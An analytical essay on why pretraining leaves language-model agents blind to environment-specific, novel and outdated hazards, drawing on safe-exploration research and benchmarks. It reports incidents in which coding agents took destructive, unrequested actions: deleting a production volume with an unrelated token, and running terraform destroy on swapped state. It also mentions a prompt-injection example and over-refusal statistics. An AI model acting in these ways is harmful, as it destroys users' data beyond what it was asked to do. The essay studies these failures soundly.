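# Hazards that pretraining cannot cover: novel, environment-specific and outdated risks

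## Safe exploration and what a pretrained model brings to it

Safe exploration is the problem of how a learning system can find out what its actions do without causing serious harm. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The early work dealt mainly with robots and small simulated worlds, and its agents started out knowing almost nothing. An agent built on a large language model starts with what the model learned from an enormous body of text. That text includes many accounts of things going wrong, so the agent can know which commands wreck a disk without having to run them. The difficulty is with the dangers that the text leaves out or gets wrong: facts true of one system only, tools that have changed since training, hazards without precedent, and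 confident false beliefs about what an action does.

### Exploration, and why it can be dangerous

An agent explores when it takes an action partly to learn what the action does. It has to explore sometimes, because an agent that only repeats its best option so far will never find a better one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, because exploring means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. An agent exploring in an Atari game might lose some points, but one flying a robot helicopter can crash it into the ground.

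The problem is worst with irreversible actions, meaning those whose effects the agent and its operators cannot undo with acceptable effort and expense. The same command can be reversible on one machine and irreversible on another. For example, an overwritten file can be restored if it was backed up the night before, but may be lost if there is no backup.

Standard exploration methods do not account for these dangers. Epsilon-greedy exploration takes the best-known action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. Suppose an agent has 100 commands available, one of which erases the disk, and ε is 0.1. Each step then carries a 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001 chance of a random erasure, and over 1,000 steps the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The method cannot reduce this risk beforehand, because the agent has to erase the disk to learn that doing so is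 bad. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes another method, R-max, which optimistically adds a bonus equal to the maximum possible reward to anything it does not yet know well. This is an especially bad rule where dangers exist, because it sends the agent towards whatever it has not tried. Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over a long stretch, could do more damage than random actions.

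They also thought the problem should often be easier than this suggests. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or buy a book about tigers, and it takes only a tiny bit of prior knowledge to see which is safer. The buyer doesn't need to know how tigers attack, or how often. In 2016, though, an agent had no obvious source for even that much knowledge. Engineers wrote it in by hand, for instance as a routine that overrides the helicopter's policy near the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which isn't the case for an agent running a power grid.

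### Ergodicity

Much of the field explored this way because the guarantees behind its methods assume ergodicity. Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and the probabilities of the next state given each state and action. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if, for every pair of states s and s′, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) takes the agent from s to s′ with probability 1. Informally, they write, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) quotes a stricter textbook definition, which requires that the agent keep returning to every state whatever fixed policy it follows.

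The assumption that the agent can always get back is convenient because visiting an unfamiliar state then takes only some time, and an algorithm can simply favour rarely visited states until it has learned enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in such an environment "there is no such thing as real danger". The assumption does not hold for a helicopter, which cannot recover on its own from a crash.

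Average reward, the usual measure of behaviour, can also mislead when losses are permanent. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better per trip, at about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it will complete 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot that takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

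Moldovan and Abbeel dropped the assumption about the world and constrained the agent instead. The agent may explore only in ways that would let it return to its starting state with at least some chosen probability δ if its operators called it back. Finding all such policies exactly is intractable in general (NP-hard), so they enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. In one of their examples, an agent considers moving to a state B and believes it is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. Both worlds have a route home from B, but the routes differ, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in. They count the move as unsafe even though a return route exists. Whether an agent can recover from a mistake therefore depends on what it knows as well as on how the world is built.

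Methods of this kind need knowledge from a source other than the dangerous act itself. Moldovan and Abbeel call it critical for safety that the agent can learn about an action before trying it, which they make possible by assuming that what happens in one place is informative about others. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) similarly tries only actions already known to satisfy the safety constraint, and it keeps a way back as it expands the known region. In both cases the designers supply the starting assumptions, whereas a pretrained language model comes with many that nobody had to write down.

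### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust in training until the model predicts text well. They first train it on very large datasets (pretraining), then train it further to make it a useful assistant (post-training). Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes this sequence for every model it released this autumn. The vast majority of providers do not change a version's weights after release, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

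The weights alone cannot delete anything. An agent is a model inside a loop, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. The surrounding program assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, definitions of the tools on offer (a name, a description, the permitted inputs), a note on file permissions and network access, the current working directory, and the user's request.
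2. The model reads the prompt and generates either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command.
3. The program executes the request and appends the output to the prompt. This output is the agent's observation.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and generates again, until it produces an answer with no tool request in it.

In Anthropic's worked example for its agent software, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that they pass. The software distinguishes actions that change something, like the edit, from those that don't, like reading the files, and developers can require a person's approval before a tool runs.

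At each step, the choice of action depends on the weights, the text in the prompt and some randomness in generation. The weights supply the pretrained prior, which is what the model expects about the world and the effects of actions before it observes the current environment. These expectations usually stay implicit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) makes them explicit by training a model solely to generate the next observation from the history and a proposed action. An ordinary agent can act without making such a prediction. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) claims in its introduction that most language-model agents lack a component that forecasts an action's direct and indirect results before execution. The introduction gives no measurement to support this, but the claim points to a real gap, since knowledge of a hazard can be present in the weights without influencing the command the agent runs.

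### The training cutoff

The prior also stops at the training cutoff, the date after which no new text went into training. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5. However, a single date overstates how current a model's knowledge is. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs through July 2025, but that its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January of that year.

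Outside measurements suggest that the thinning can start much earlier. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the dates at which accuracy fell. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Some of the middle drop may come from unanswered questions rather than missing knowledge, since the model declined nearly half of the questions for that period. Models are also unreliable at reporting their own cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its accuracy actually fell. One cause of such gaps is the training data, and *Dated Data* (2024) traces them to leftover near-copies of documents and to web snapshots that contain a good deal of text older than the snapshot.

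A model's answer can be out of date without appearing so. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, whose knowledge by their measure ends around October 2023, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for intervention. The European Union had adopted exactly that level as its limit in February 2024. The model answered from older, laxer American standards and expressed no doubt. This is one anecdote from one model, but nothing in the question would have given a reader reason to check whether the answer was current.

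### Four places to learn of a danger

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a server where one large directory holds the only copy of a company's records. The agent could learn from four sources that deleting this directory would be a disaster.

An agent deciding whether to delete a directory can learn what the deletion would do in four ways. Its weights hold general facts, such as what a delete command does, that companies keep records, and that people regret deleting them, but nothing about this directory unless somebody published a description of the server before the training cutoff. The agent can also read the text available to it, including its instructions, the tool definitions, any documentation it opens, and the reply if it asks a person. A single line in a file, such as "do not touch, no backup", is enough to warn it. It can observe without risk by listing the directory,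 looking at the dates on the files, or checking whether a backup job exists. Finally, it can run the command and see what happens, which is trial, or learning what an action does by taking it in the real environment.

What an agent learns by trial stays in its prompt and is lost when the session ends unless someone stores it. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) store it in two ways. The agent writes short tips after each attempt and retrieves relevant ones later, and the researchers then train the lessons into the model's weights. They want agents to explore more because pretrained priors often do not match the rules of the environment. One of their agents, told to turn on a red light bulb, kept trying to act on a bulb that was not in the room instead of looking for one.

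Their test environments are simulations, where a failed attempt costs nothing. For agents that operate real computers, *R-WoM* (2025) starts from the opposite premise, that so many actions are irreversible or costly to undo that naive trial and error is infeasible. The two positions are compatible, and the tension between them is most of the difficulty: the prior may be wrong about the environment at hand, and the most direct way of correcting it is sometimes the accident itself. (Whether some dangers leave no other way is a question with theorems attached, Cohen and colleagues' among them.)

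### What the prior plausibly saves

On a Unix machine, the command `rm -rf` followed by a directory name deletes the directory and everything in it, without asking for confirmation or moving the files to a recycle bin. An epsilon-greedy agent would learn this by running the command and losing the files. A language model has the command's manual in its training data, along with years of forum posts by people who deleted the wrong files because they typed a stray space. Similarly, a robot doesn't need to mix household bleach with an ammonia cleaner to discover that the mixture gives off toxic chloramine gas, because this is already well known. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper treated this as a research problem, but a current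 language model would almost certainly advise against it unprompted.

Pretrained knowledge of a danger helps most when actions are irreversible, because without it each agent would have to cause the harm at least once to learn to avoid it. This benefit is hard to measure, since avoided accidents leave no record. It also depends on the prior giving the danger enough weight that the agent checks, asks or refrains the first time. Knowing that recursive deletion is generally dangerous does little good if the agent is quite sure that a particular directory holds only temporary files.

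The value of such confidence depends on its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. Of the claims that a well-calibrated model holds with 80% confidence, about 80% are true. Suppose an agent deletes a directory whenever it is 99% confident that the contents are disposable. Over 1,000 deletions, it would destroy something that mattered about 10 times if its confidence were calibrated, but about 200 times if the contents were actually disposable only 80% of the time. The agent could not tell these cases apart from its confidence alone, which would be 99% in both.

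More knowledge does not settle this. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. The model gave more right answers than its predecessor, but also slightly more wrong ones, where it could have declined to answer. The test is only a rough measure of calibration, because it marks answers as right, wrong or declined without recording how confident the model was. Amodei and colleagues described an older form of the problem in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their errors. They also gave the example of a cleaning robot that has never encountered pets and tries to wash the ones in an office with soap.

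## What it means for pretraining not to cover a hazard

A hazard is a combination of a situation and an action that leads to serious harm. For example, deleting a directory is a hazard when the directory holds the only copy of a company's records. Pretraining covers a hazard when the pretrained prior gives it enough probability that the agent checks, asks or refrains the first time it faces the hazard. The agent doesn't need to know the particular fact that makes the action dangerous. If it looks for a backup before deleting the directory to free up space, its prior covers the hazard, even though nobody has told it what the directory contains.

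How likely a loss must be to justify a check depends on the stakes. A 1% chance of losing a company's records justifies one, but a 1% chance of losing a file that takes a minute to recreate hardly does. False alarms also matter, because a model could cover every hazard by treating everything as dangerous. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, varies how risky a task looks independently of whether the agent has permission to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, so it would be little help to someone whose ordinary work looks risky.

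### Four ways in which coverage fails

An unprecedented hazard is of a kind that no record available at training describes, as mixing bleach with ammonia was for the first person who did it. An environment-specific hazard comes from how a particular system is arranged. For example, an employee may keep payroll files in a directory called `tmp`, a name that normally marks temporary files. An outdated belief was true when the model learned it but has since become false, for instance because a tool no longer keeps copies of deleted files. The agent may also be mistaken about an action's effect, such as thinking that a command archives a directory when the command actually deletes it.

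A missing precedent, a local fact or a changed tool can each cause a mistaken belief of this kind. For example, an agent may think a deletion is harmless because nobody has yet seen this sort of deletion go wrong, because of the directory's name, or because the tool used to keep copies.

A model may also misjudge a hazard when none of these causes is present. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) classify the reasons models produce plausible falsehoods. One is that training text contains errors, which models sometimes repeat. For example, a model may repeat a wrong command from a forum post. Models also make mistakes on questions they could have worked out from correct text. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A related model that reasons step by step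 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

An investigator who concludes that "the agent thought the command was safe" still needs to find out why it thought so, because the remedy depends on the reason. Current documentation corrects an outdated belief about a tool, but an agent that reads it still won't know that `tmp` contains payroll files.

### Silence and misdirection

When the prior fails to cover a hazard, the agent either has no particular expectation about what an action will do in the current environment (silence) or expects the action to be safe (misdirection). An agent in silence has at least some uncertainty that could prompt it to investigate, whereas a misdirected agent has no reason to.

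Researchers made much the same distinction for simpler systems before language-model agents existed. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) separates known unknowns, which are errors that a model makes with low confidence, from unknown unknowns, which it makes with high confidence. Its example is an image classifier that confidently mislabels white dogs. Unknown unknowns can arise when the training data do not represent the inputs the model receives in use. Methods that look for errors where the model is unsure cannot find them. Likewise, telling an agent to ask whenever it is in doubt helps when pretraining taught it nothing about a hazard, but not when pretraining misled it, because it will then be confident in the wrong answer.

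A gap in pretraining can also easily mislead the model. Pretraining teaches it nothing about a particular company's `tmp` directory but a great deal about directories called `tmp`, so it treats this one like the others. Generalising this way is usually right, since a model that could not do so would be useless on any machine it had not read about.

Training can also encourage a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such guessing to the way most tests of language models are scored. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

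*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. An action that gains 1 point if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails corresponds to t = 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. Ordinary benchmarks deduct nothing for mistakes, which corresponds to t = 0, so they prepare a model poorly for actions such as deleting files.

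### Knowing a danger and acting anyway

An agent can also have the right belief and fail to use it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured how often this happens. They ran agents in ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model simulates the tools, and collected 934 runs. After automatic and manual filtering they kept 328 in which the agent did something risky, and they turned each of these into three tests:

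1. In the knowledge test, the model reads a short abstract description and judges whether the action is risky. One such description has a user with a nearly full disk and an agent that deletes files without verifying their importance.
2. In the identification test, the model judges the actual record of the run, with the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' output.
3. In the execution test, the record stops before the risky step and the model chooses what to do next.

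All nine models scored above 98% on knowledge, but they averaged 78.2% on identification (range 60.4% to 88.4%) and 13.3% on execution (range 4.9% to 25.6%). Better recognition did not bring safer behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.4% of the risks and acted safely in 18.3% of the cases, while the older GPT-4 recognised 60.4% and acted safely in 18.6%. The gap between recognising and acting was almost uncorrelated with a model's general ability (−0.06).

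These figures probably overstate the gap. Every item was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks on knowledge and identification. The execution test was much stricter, because it counted an action as safe only if another language model gave it the top score on a 0–3 scale. Its starting points also came from runs that had already gone wrong once, so 13.3% does not estimate how often agents behave safely in ordinary work. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025.

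I think the main finding holds despite these objections, given what happened when the researchers added general safety guidelines to the prompt.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test rose from 18.3% to 55.2%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's rose from 15.6% to 69.2%. Claude reached 79.6% when the same model also reviewed each proposed action. Neither change supplied facts about the files or accounts at stake, so the models must already have had much of what they needed.

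Two studies of harmful or forbidden requests suggest that models can use tools unsafely even when they understand the rules. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that some models refused a request in text but still made the tool call. In the worst case, this happened for 66% of the requests refused in chat. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested a single simulated domain, concludes that poor understanding of the rules was not the main cause of unsafe tool use.

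Newer evidence points more to failures to recognise the risk. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 scenarios in which the danger arises from ordinary use. The leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to fulfil the request, and in 27–40% when there was none. Models generally acted more safely when their written reasoning weighed the risk, although one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the consequences. In the most common kind of unsafe case, the model carried out the request and its reasoning did not recognise the risk. Human annotators agreed only moderately about what counts as recognition, so this breakdown is rough.

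*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems by writing an agent's expected loss as Δ = R + I. The belief–action gap, R, is what the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its own beliefs. The value of perfect information, I, is what it could expect to gain by learning the true state before choosing.

They estimated R and I for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as it moved around a 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. When the model had to act without reasoning, the loss was 0.681 (0.467 for R and 0.214 for I). After reasoning, it was 0.582 (0.268 for R and 0.314 for I). The model's actions fitted its beliefs better after reasoning, but the beliefs, as the researchers decoded them from its internal activations, were vaguer. In three collisions with a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked but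 went that way anyway. The same formula applies to a company's server, though that is a very different environment from a grid world.

### Attackers and wrong goals

Deliberate deception is a separate problem. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe a retrieved document that asks an agent to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing user 7731. The agent's mistake is about whose instruction it is following. An attacker can also study the agent's defences and rewrite the document in response, which does not happen with an accidental hazard such as a badly labelled directory.

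An agent with a wrong goal may have no false beliefs. If its training rewarded it only for how much disk space it freed, for example, it might delete a directory that it knows holds the company's only records.

A rough way to tell these cases apart is to give the agent the missing fact and repeat the decision. If it now leaves the directory alone, its prior did not cover the hazard. If it still deletes the directory, the problem is in its goals or in how it turns beliefs into actions.

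### Two environments that look the same

Suppose two servers have the same directory names, tools and documentation, and an agent receives the same request on each. Deleting a directory would be harmless on one server, where it contains temporary files, but ruinous on the other, where it contains the only copy of the company's records. The agent can't see anything before the deletion that distinguishes the two servers.

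With the same weights and the same prompt, the agent must delete with the same probability q on both servers. Suppose a harmless deletion gains 1 and a ruinous one loses 1,000. The agent then falls short of the best choice by 1 − q on the harmless server and by 1,000q on the ruinous one. At q = 0.5, these shortfalls are 0.5 and 500. They are equal at q = 1/1001, but then the agent almost never deletes and forgoes nearly all of the gain on the harmless server. No policy does well on both servers, and a more intelligent agent would do no better, because it would have no more information to tell them apart.

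Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe the general problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. If an agent can learn only by trying actions, any untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster". Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of two actions brings high reward forever and the other brings low reward forever, but the agent cannot tell which is which. The 2025 paper groups solutions by whether they assume that the agent can recover from any error, has prior knowledge, or can ask for help.

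An agent cannot always solve the problem by doing nothing until it has learned more. Liaw and Plaut (2026) show this with an example in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each of T rounds, their agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a course of action. Every input is far from anything familiar. In one possible world, each commitment earns 1, so an agent that never commits misses out on T points. In the other, even one commitment loses an amount proportional to T. The agent cannot find out which world it is in by waiting, because abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have done.

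An observation that distinguishes the two worlds does help. Suppose the agent can find out which server it is on by looking for a backup and opening a few files, and that doing so subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome. Let p be the probability that the server is the ruinous one. Deleting at once has an expected value of (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000. Checking first, and deleting only if the server is harmless, has an expected value of (1 − p) × 1 − 0.1.

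| Probability of the ruinous case | Delete at once | Check first | Leave it alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −949.95 | −0.05 | 0 | Leave it alone |
| 0.01 | −9.01 | 0.89 | 0 | Check first |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Delete or check |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | Delete at once |

Checking is better than deleting when p × 1,000 exceeds 0.1, that is, when p exceeds 0.0001. In general, the threshold is the loss from checking divided by the loss the check would prevent, and it does not depend on the gain from acting. This gives a precise meaning to "enough probability" in the definition of coverage, at least for an agent that weighs losses this way and has a reliable check available.

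Now suppose that the true probability is 0.01 and the agent believes it is 0.00001. The agent deletes without checking and expects to gain 0.99, but the true expected value of deleting is −9.01. In Okcu and colleagues' terms, R is zero because deleting is the best action given the agent's belief. I is only about 0.01, a tenth of what the agent loses by checking, whereas with the correct belief it would be 0.99. Both quantities are expectations under the agent's own belief, so a misdirected agent looks fine on both.

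The check also has to be reliable. If it missed one ruinous case in ten, then at p = 0.01 checking and deleting would be worth 0.99 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.11, and the agent would do better to leave the directory alone. The check could easily miss such a case if a backup job exists but has been failing for months.

### Would more or better data close the gap?

Developers can close some of these gaps in today's training data. Removing errors from the training text prevents the model from learning them, and post-training already reduces some common misconceptions. Writing more often about rarely documented dangers should also help. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from any pattern. It shows that a calibrated pretrained model will state such facts falsely at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly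 once in training, even if the training text contains no errors. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the expected error rate is about 20%. The argument gives no such minimum for facts that appear repeatedly.

Training on newer data corrects outdated beliefs until the facts change again. No data can record a hazard that has never occurred, although a model that knows some chemistry might still suspect that an untried mixture is dangerous.

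Facts about one particular system are the hardest for pretraining to cover, because nobody publishes them. A company could train a model on its own records, but the model would be out of date as soon as an employee moved a file. Li and Zhao make a similar argument about permission. The command to delete user 7731 is the same text whether or not the user authorised it, so they conclude that training cannot put this kind of safety into the weights and that a separate program must enforce permissions. They are right that the weights cannot contain what a user authorised this morning, but they go too far in treating that information as absent from everything the model reads, since the user can write it in the prompt and the agent can ask for it.

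More data of the same kind can even make things worse. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car cannot tell a road with an ambulance from a road without one, so it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over, and more practice in that simulator will not help. The paper defines a blind spot as a state, as the agent perceives it, that corresponds to at least one real situation in which the agent's learned action is unacceptable. One bad outcome is therefore enough to prove that a state is a blind spot, but no number of good outcomes can prove that it isn't, because the next situation that looks the same may be different.

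Pretraining text includes reports of people safely emptying their `tmp` directories, but those reports come from other people's machines. If an agent had read about 100,000 such directories and only one had held anything important, it could reasonably estimate a probability of 0.00001 that the next one does. That estimate would be accurate for the directories in its training text but could be badly wrong for the server it is working on.

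The objection is strongest when limited to the claim that training data could teach a model when to look. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size and colour when the blind spot is ambulances. Similarly, a model could learn that a large directory on a company's live server deserves a check whatever its name. Kalai and colleagues also stress that confident falsehoods are not inevitable after post-training, because a model can always answer "I don't know". Better training could therefore replace many confident errors with admissions of ignorance, and prompt the agent to check. But the agent would still have to learn from the server, or from somebody who works on it, that this directory has no backup.

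## Hazards that depend on how one system is set up

Whether a particular directory has a backup is a configuration fact, meaning that it depends on how somebody set up one system and could have been different. Most such facts are private, and companies have good reason to hide what a given access key can open. There are also too many for pretraining to cover. A firm with 40 disks, each either disposable or not, could have any of 2^40 arrangements, about a trillion, and knowing how other firms arrange their disks does not reveal which one it has. The facts also keep changing, and many arise only after training, sometimes a few minutes before the agent needs them.

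At best, pretraining teaches a model how systems are usually set up. It may learn, for example, that test systems don't contain live data and that backups are stored separately from whatever they back up. These expectations are mostly right, but a widely used agent will also run into exceptions. If an expectation about backups holds on 999 systems in 1,000, and agents rely on it on 100,000 systems, it will be false on about 100 of them. Copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistake on all 100, unless they can see something that distinguishes these systems from the rest.

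### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a programming agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting provider. The AI Incident Database's entry *Jer Crane* dates the loss to 24 April. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He describes the following steps:

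1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes, and ran into a credential mismatch (login details that did not match what the system expected).
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's word for a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. For this it needed an API token, a kind of password that a program sends along with its requests. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
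4. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, and the backups that Crane could use disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that his customers had no records for. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

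### Expectations that were usual but false here

The plan made sense only if the deletion would stay within staging. Staging environments are normally meant to contain changes in this way, and Railway presents its own as doing so. In the company's statement on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that environments separate production from staging, "so an action in one doesn't reach into another".

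Railway's technical documentation, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment. Developers can look up or adjust an instance, but a delete request applies to the whole volume, with the warning that it "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". An ID that an agent finds in staging could therefore belong to a volume that production also uses. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the production volume's ID got into the request. The two environments may have shared the volume, or the agent may have picked up the wrong ID.

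The other usual expectation was that backups survive the loss of the original, as they do on many services. Google Cloud's *About backups*, for example, describes a storage service that keeps backups independently of the volume, so customers can restore the data after deleting the volume. Railway's service worked differently, which the company disclosed in one line of a list of caveats on its *Backups* page: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." There is no evidence that the agent considered backups. Crane seems to have expected them to survive, since he complains that Railway buried the line in its documentation.

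Crane also wrongly assumed that the token, which he had created for managing domains, could do nothing else. He writes that he would never have stored it had he known that it could delete production volumes. The accident happened only because both he and the agent made mistakes.

Railway had published its rules on deletion and backups, so the agent could have looked them up, and a model might even have learned them in training. But no published page could have shown that this particular ID led to the production data, that this token gave access to the whole account, or that PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere. The danger came from combining Railway's rules with these facts, which existed only inside PocketOS's account.

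### The agent's "confession"

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. In its reply, which Crane calls a written confession, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume ID, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also listed the safety rules it had broken.

The reply is weak evidence of what happened before the deletion. The model generated it afterwards, from a prompt that included the record of the run, the deletion and a question about its reasons. It had no separate log of its earlier beliefs. Anyone who read the same record could have written much the same explanation, whether or not it was true. The agent's output from before it sent the request would be better evidence, but Crane does not quote any of it.

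The list of broken rules has a similar problem. The agent quotes a blanket instruction never to guess and a rule against destructive git commands unless the user asks for them (git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files). Deleting a disk is arguably worse, as the agent pointed out, but the git rule doesn't mention disks, and nothing shows that the model connected either rule with the deletion before it acted. The explanation about staging is more credible, mainly because it fits both the task and the way Railway's delete request worked.

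### What Railway recovered and changed

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, though it later did so. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery, and reports that the data came back apparently in full. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps its own "disaster backups" off-site whether or not a customer configures any, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane was therefore right about the backups he could reach, but he did not know about other copies. Whether the deletion was irreversible depended on a fact about Railway's internal systems that its own staff needed more than a day to establish.

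The two men also disagree about tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that this token had access to the entire account, but that Railway also offers narrower ones, some limited to a single project and environment. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced one with too much access.

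Railway also changed how deletion works. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but a request like the agent's took effect at once. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to such requests and began to delay the deletion of backups too, so a `volumeDelete` request was no longer immediate and final. By August the new rule was causing confusion. In the support thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer who had tried every way of deleting a volume thought a fault was keeping it there, but the 48 hours had not yet passed.

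Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't cover every way of losing a volume's contents. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) describes how a customer accidentally replaced a production volume in May. The customer was told that deleting a volume starts the 48-hour period, but wiping it does not. A person or agent who has learned that Railway deletions can be undone still needs to know whether a command deletes a volume or wipes it.

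### A record of the wrong servers

Two months before the PocketOS incident, on 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, networks and databases according to a written description. Terraform records what it manages in a "state file", and the command `terraform destroy` removes everything listed there, so the same command can be harmless or ruinous depending on which state file Terraform is using.

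Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had switched computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to duplicate it. He stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. While the agent was working, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then wrote that destroying the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them, and ran the command. The database, network, load balancers and automatic backups disappeared. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

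Fortune (2026) traces the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". The missing state file started the trouble, but by itself it only produced unwanted duplicates. The real platform was destroyed after the file was restored and Terraform's record included the platform again.

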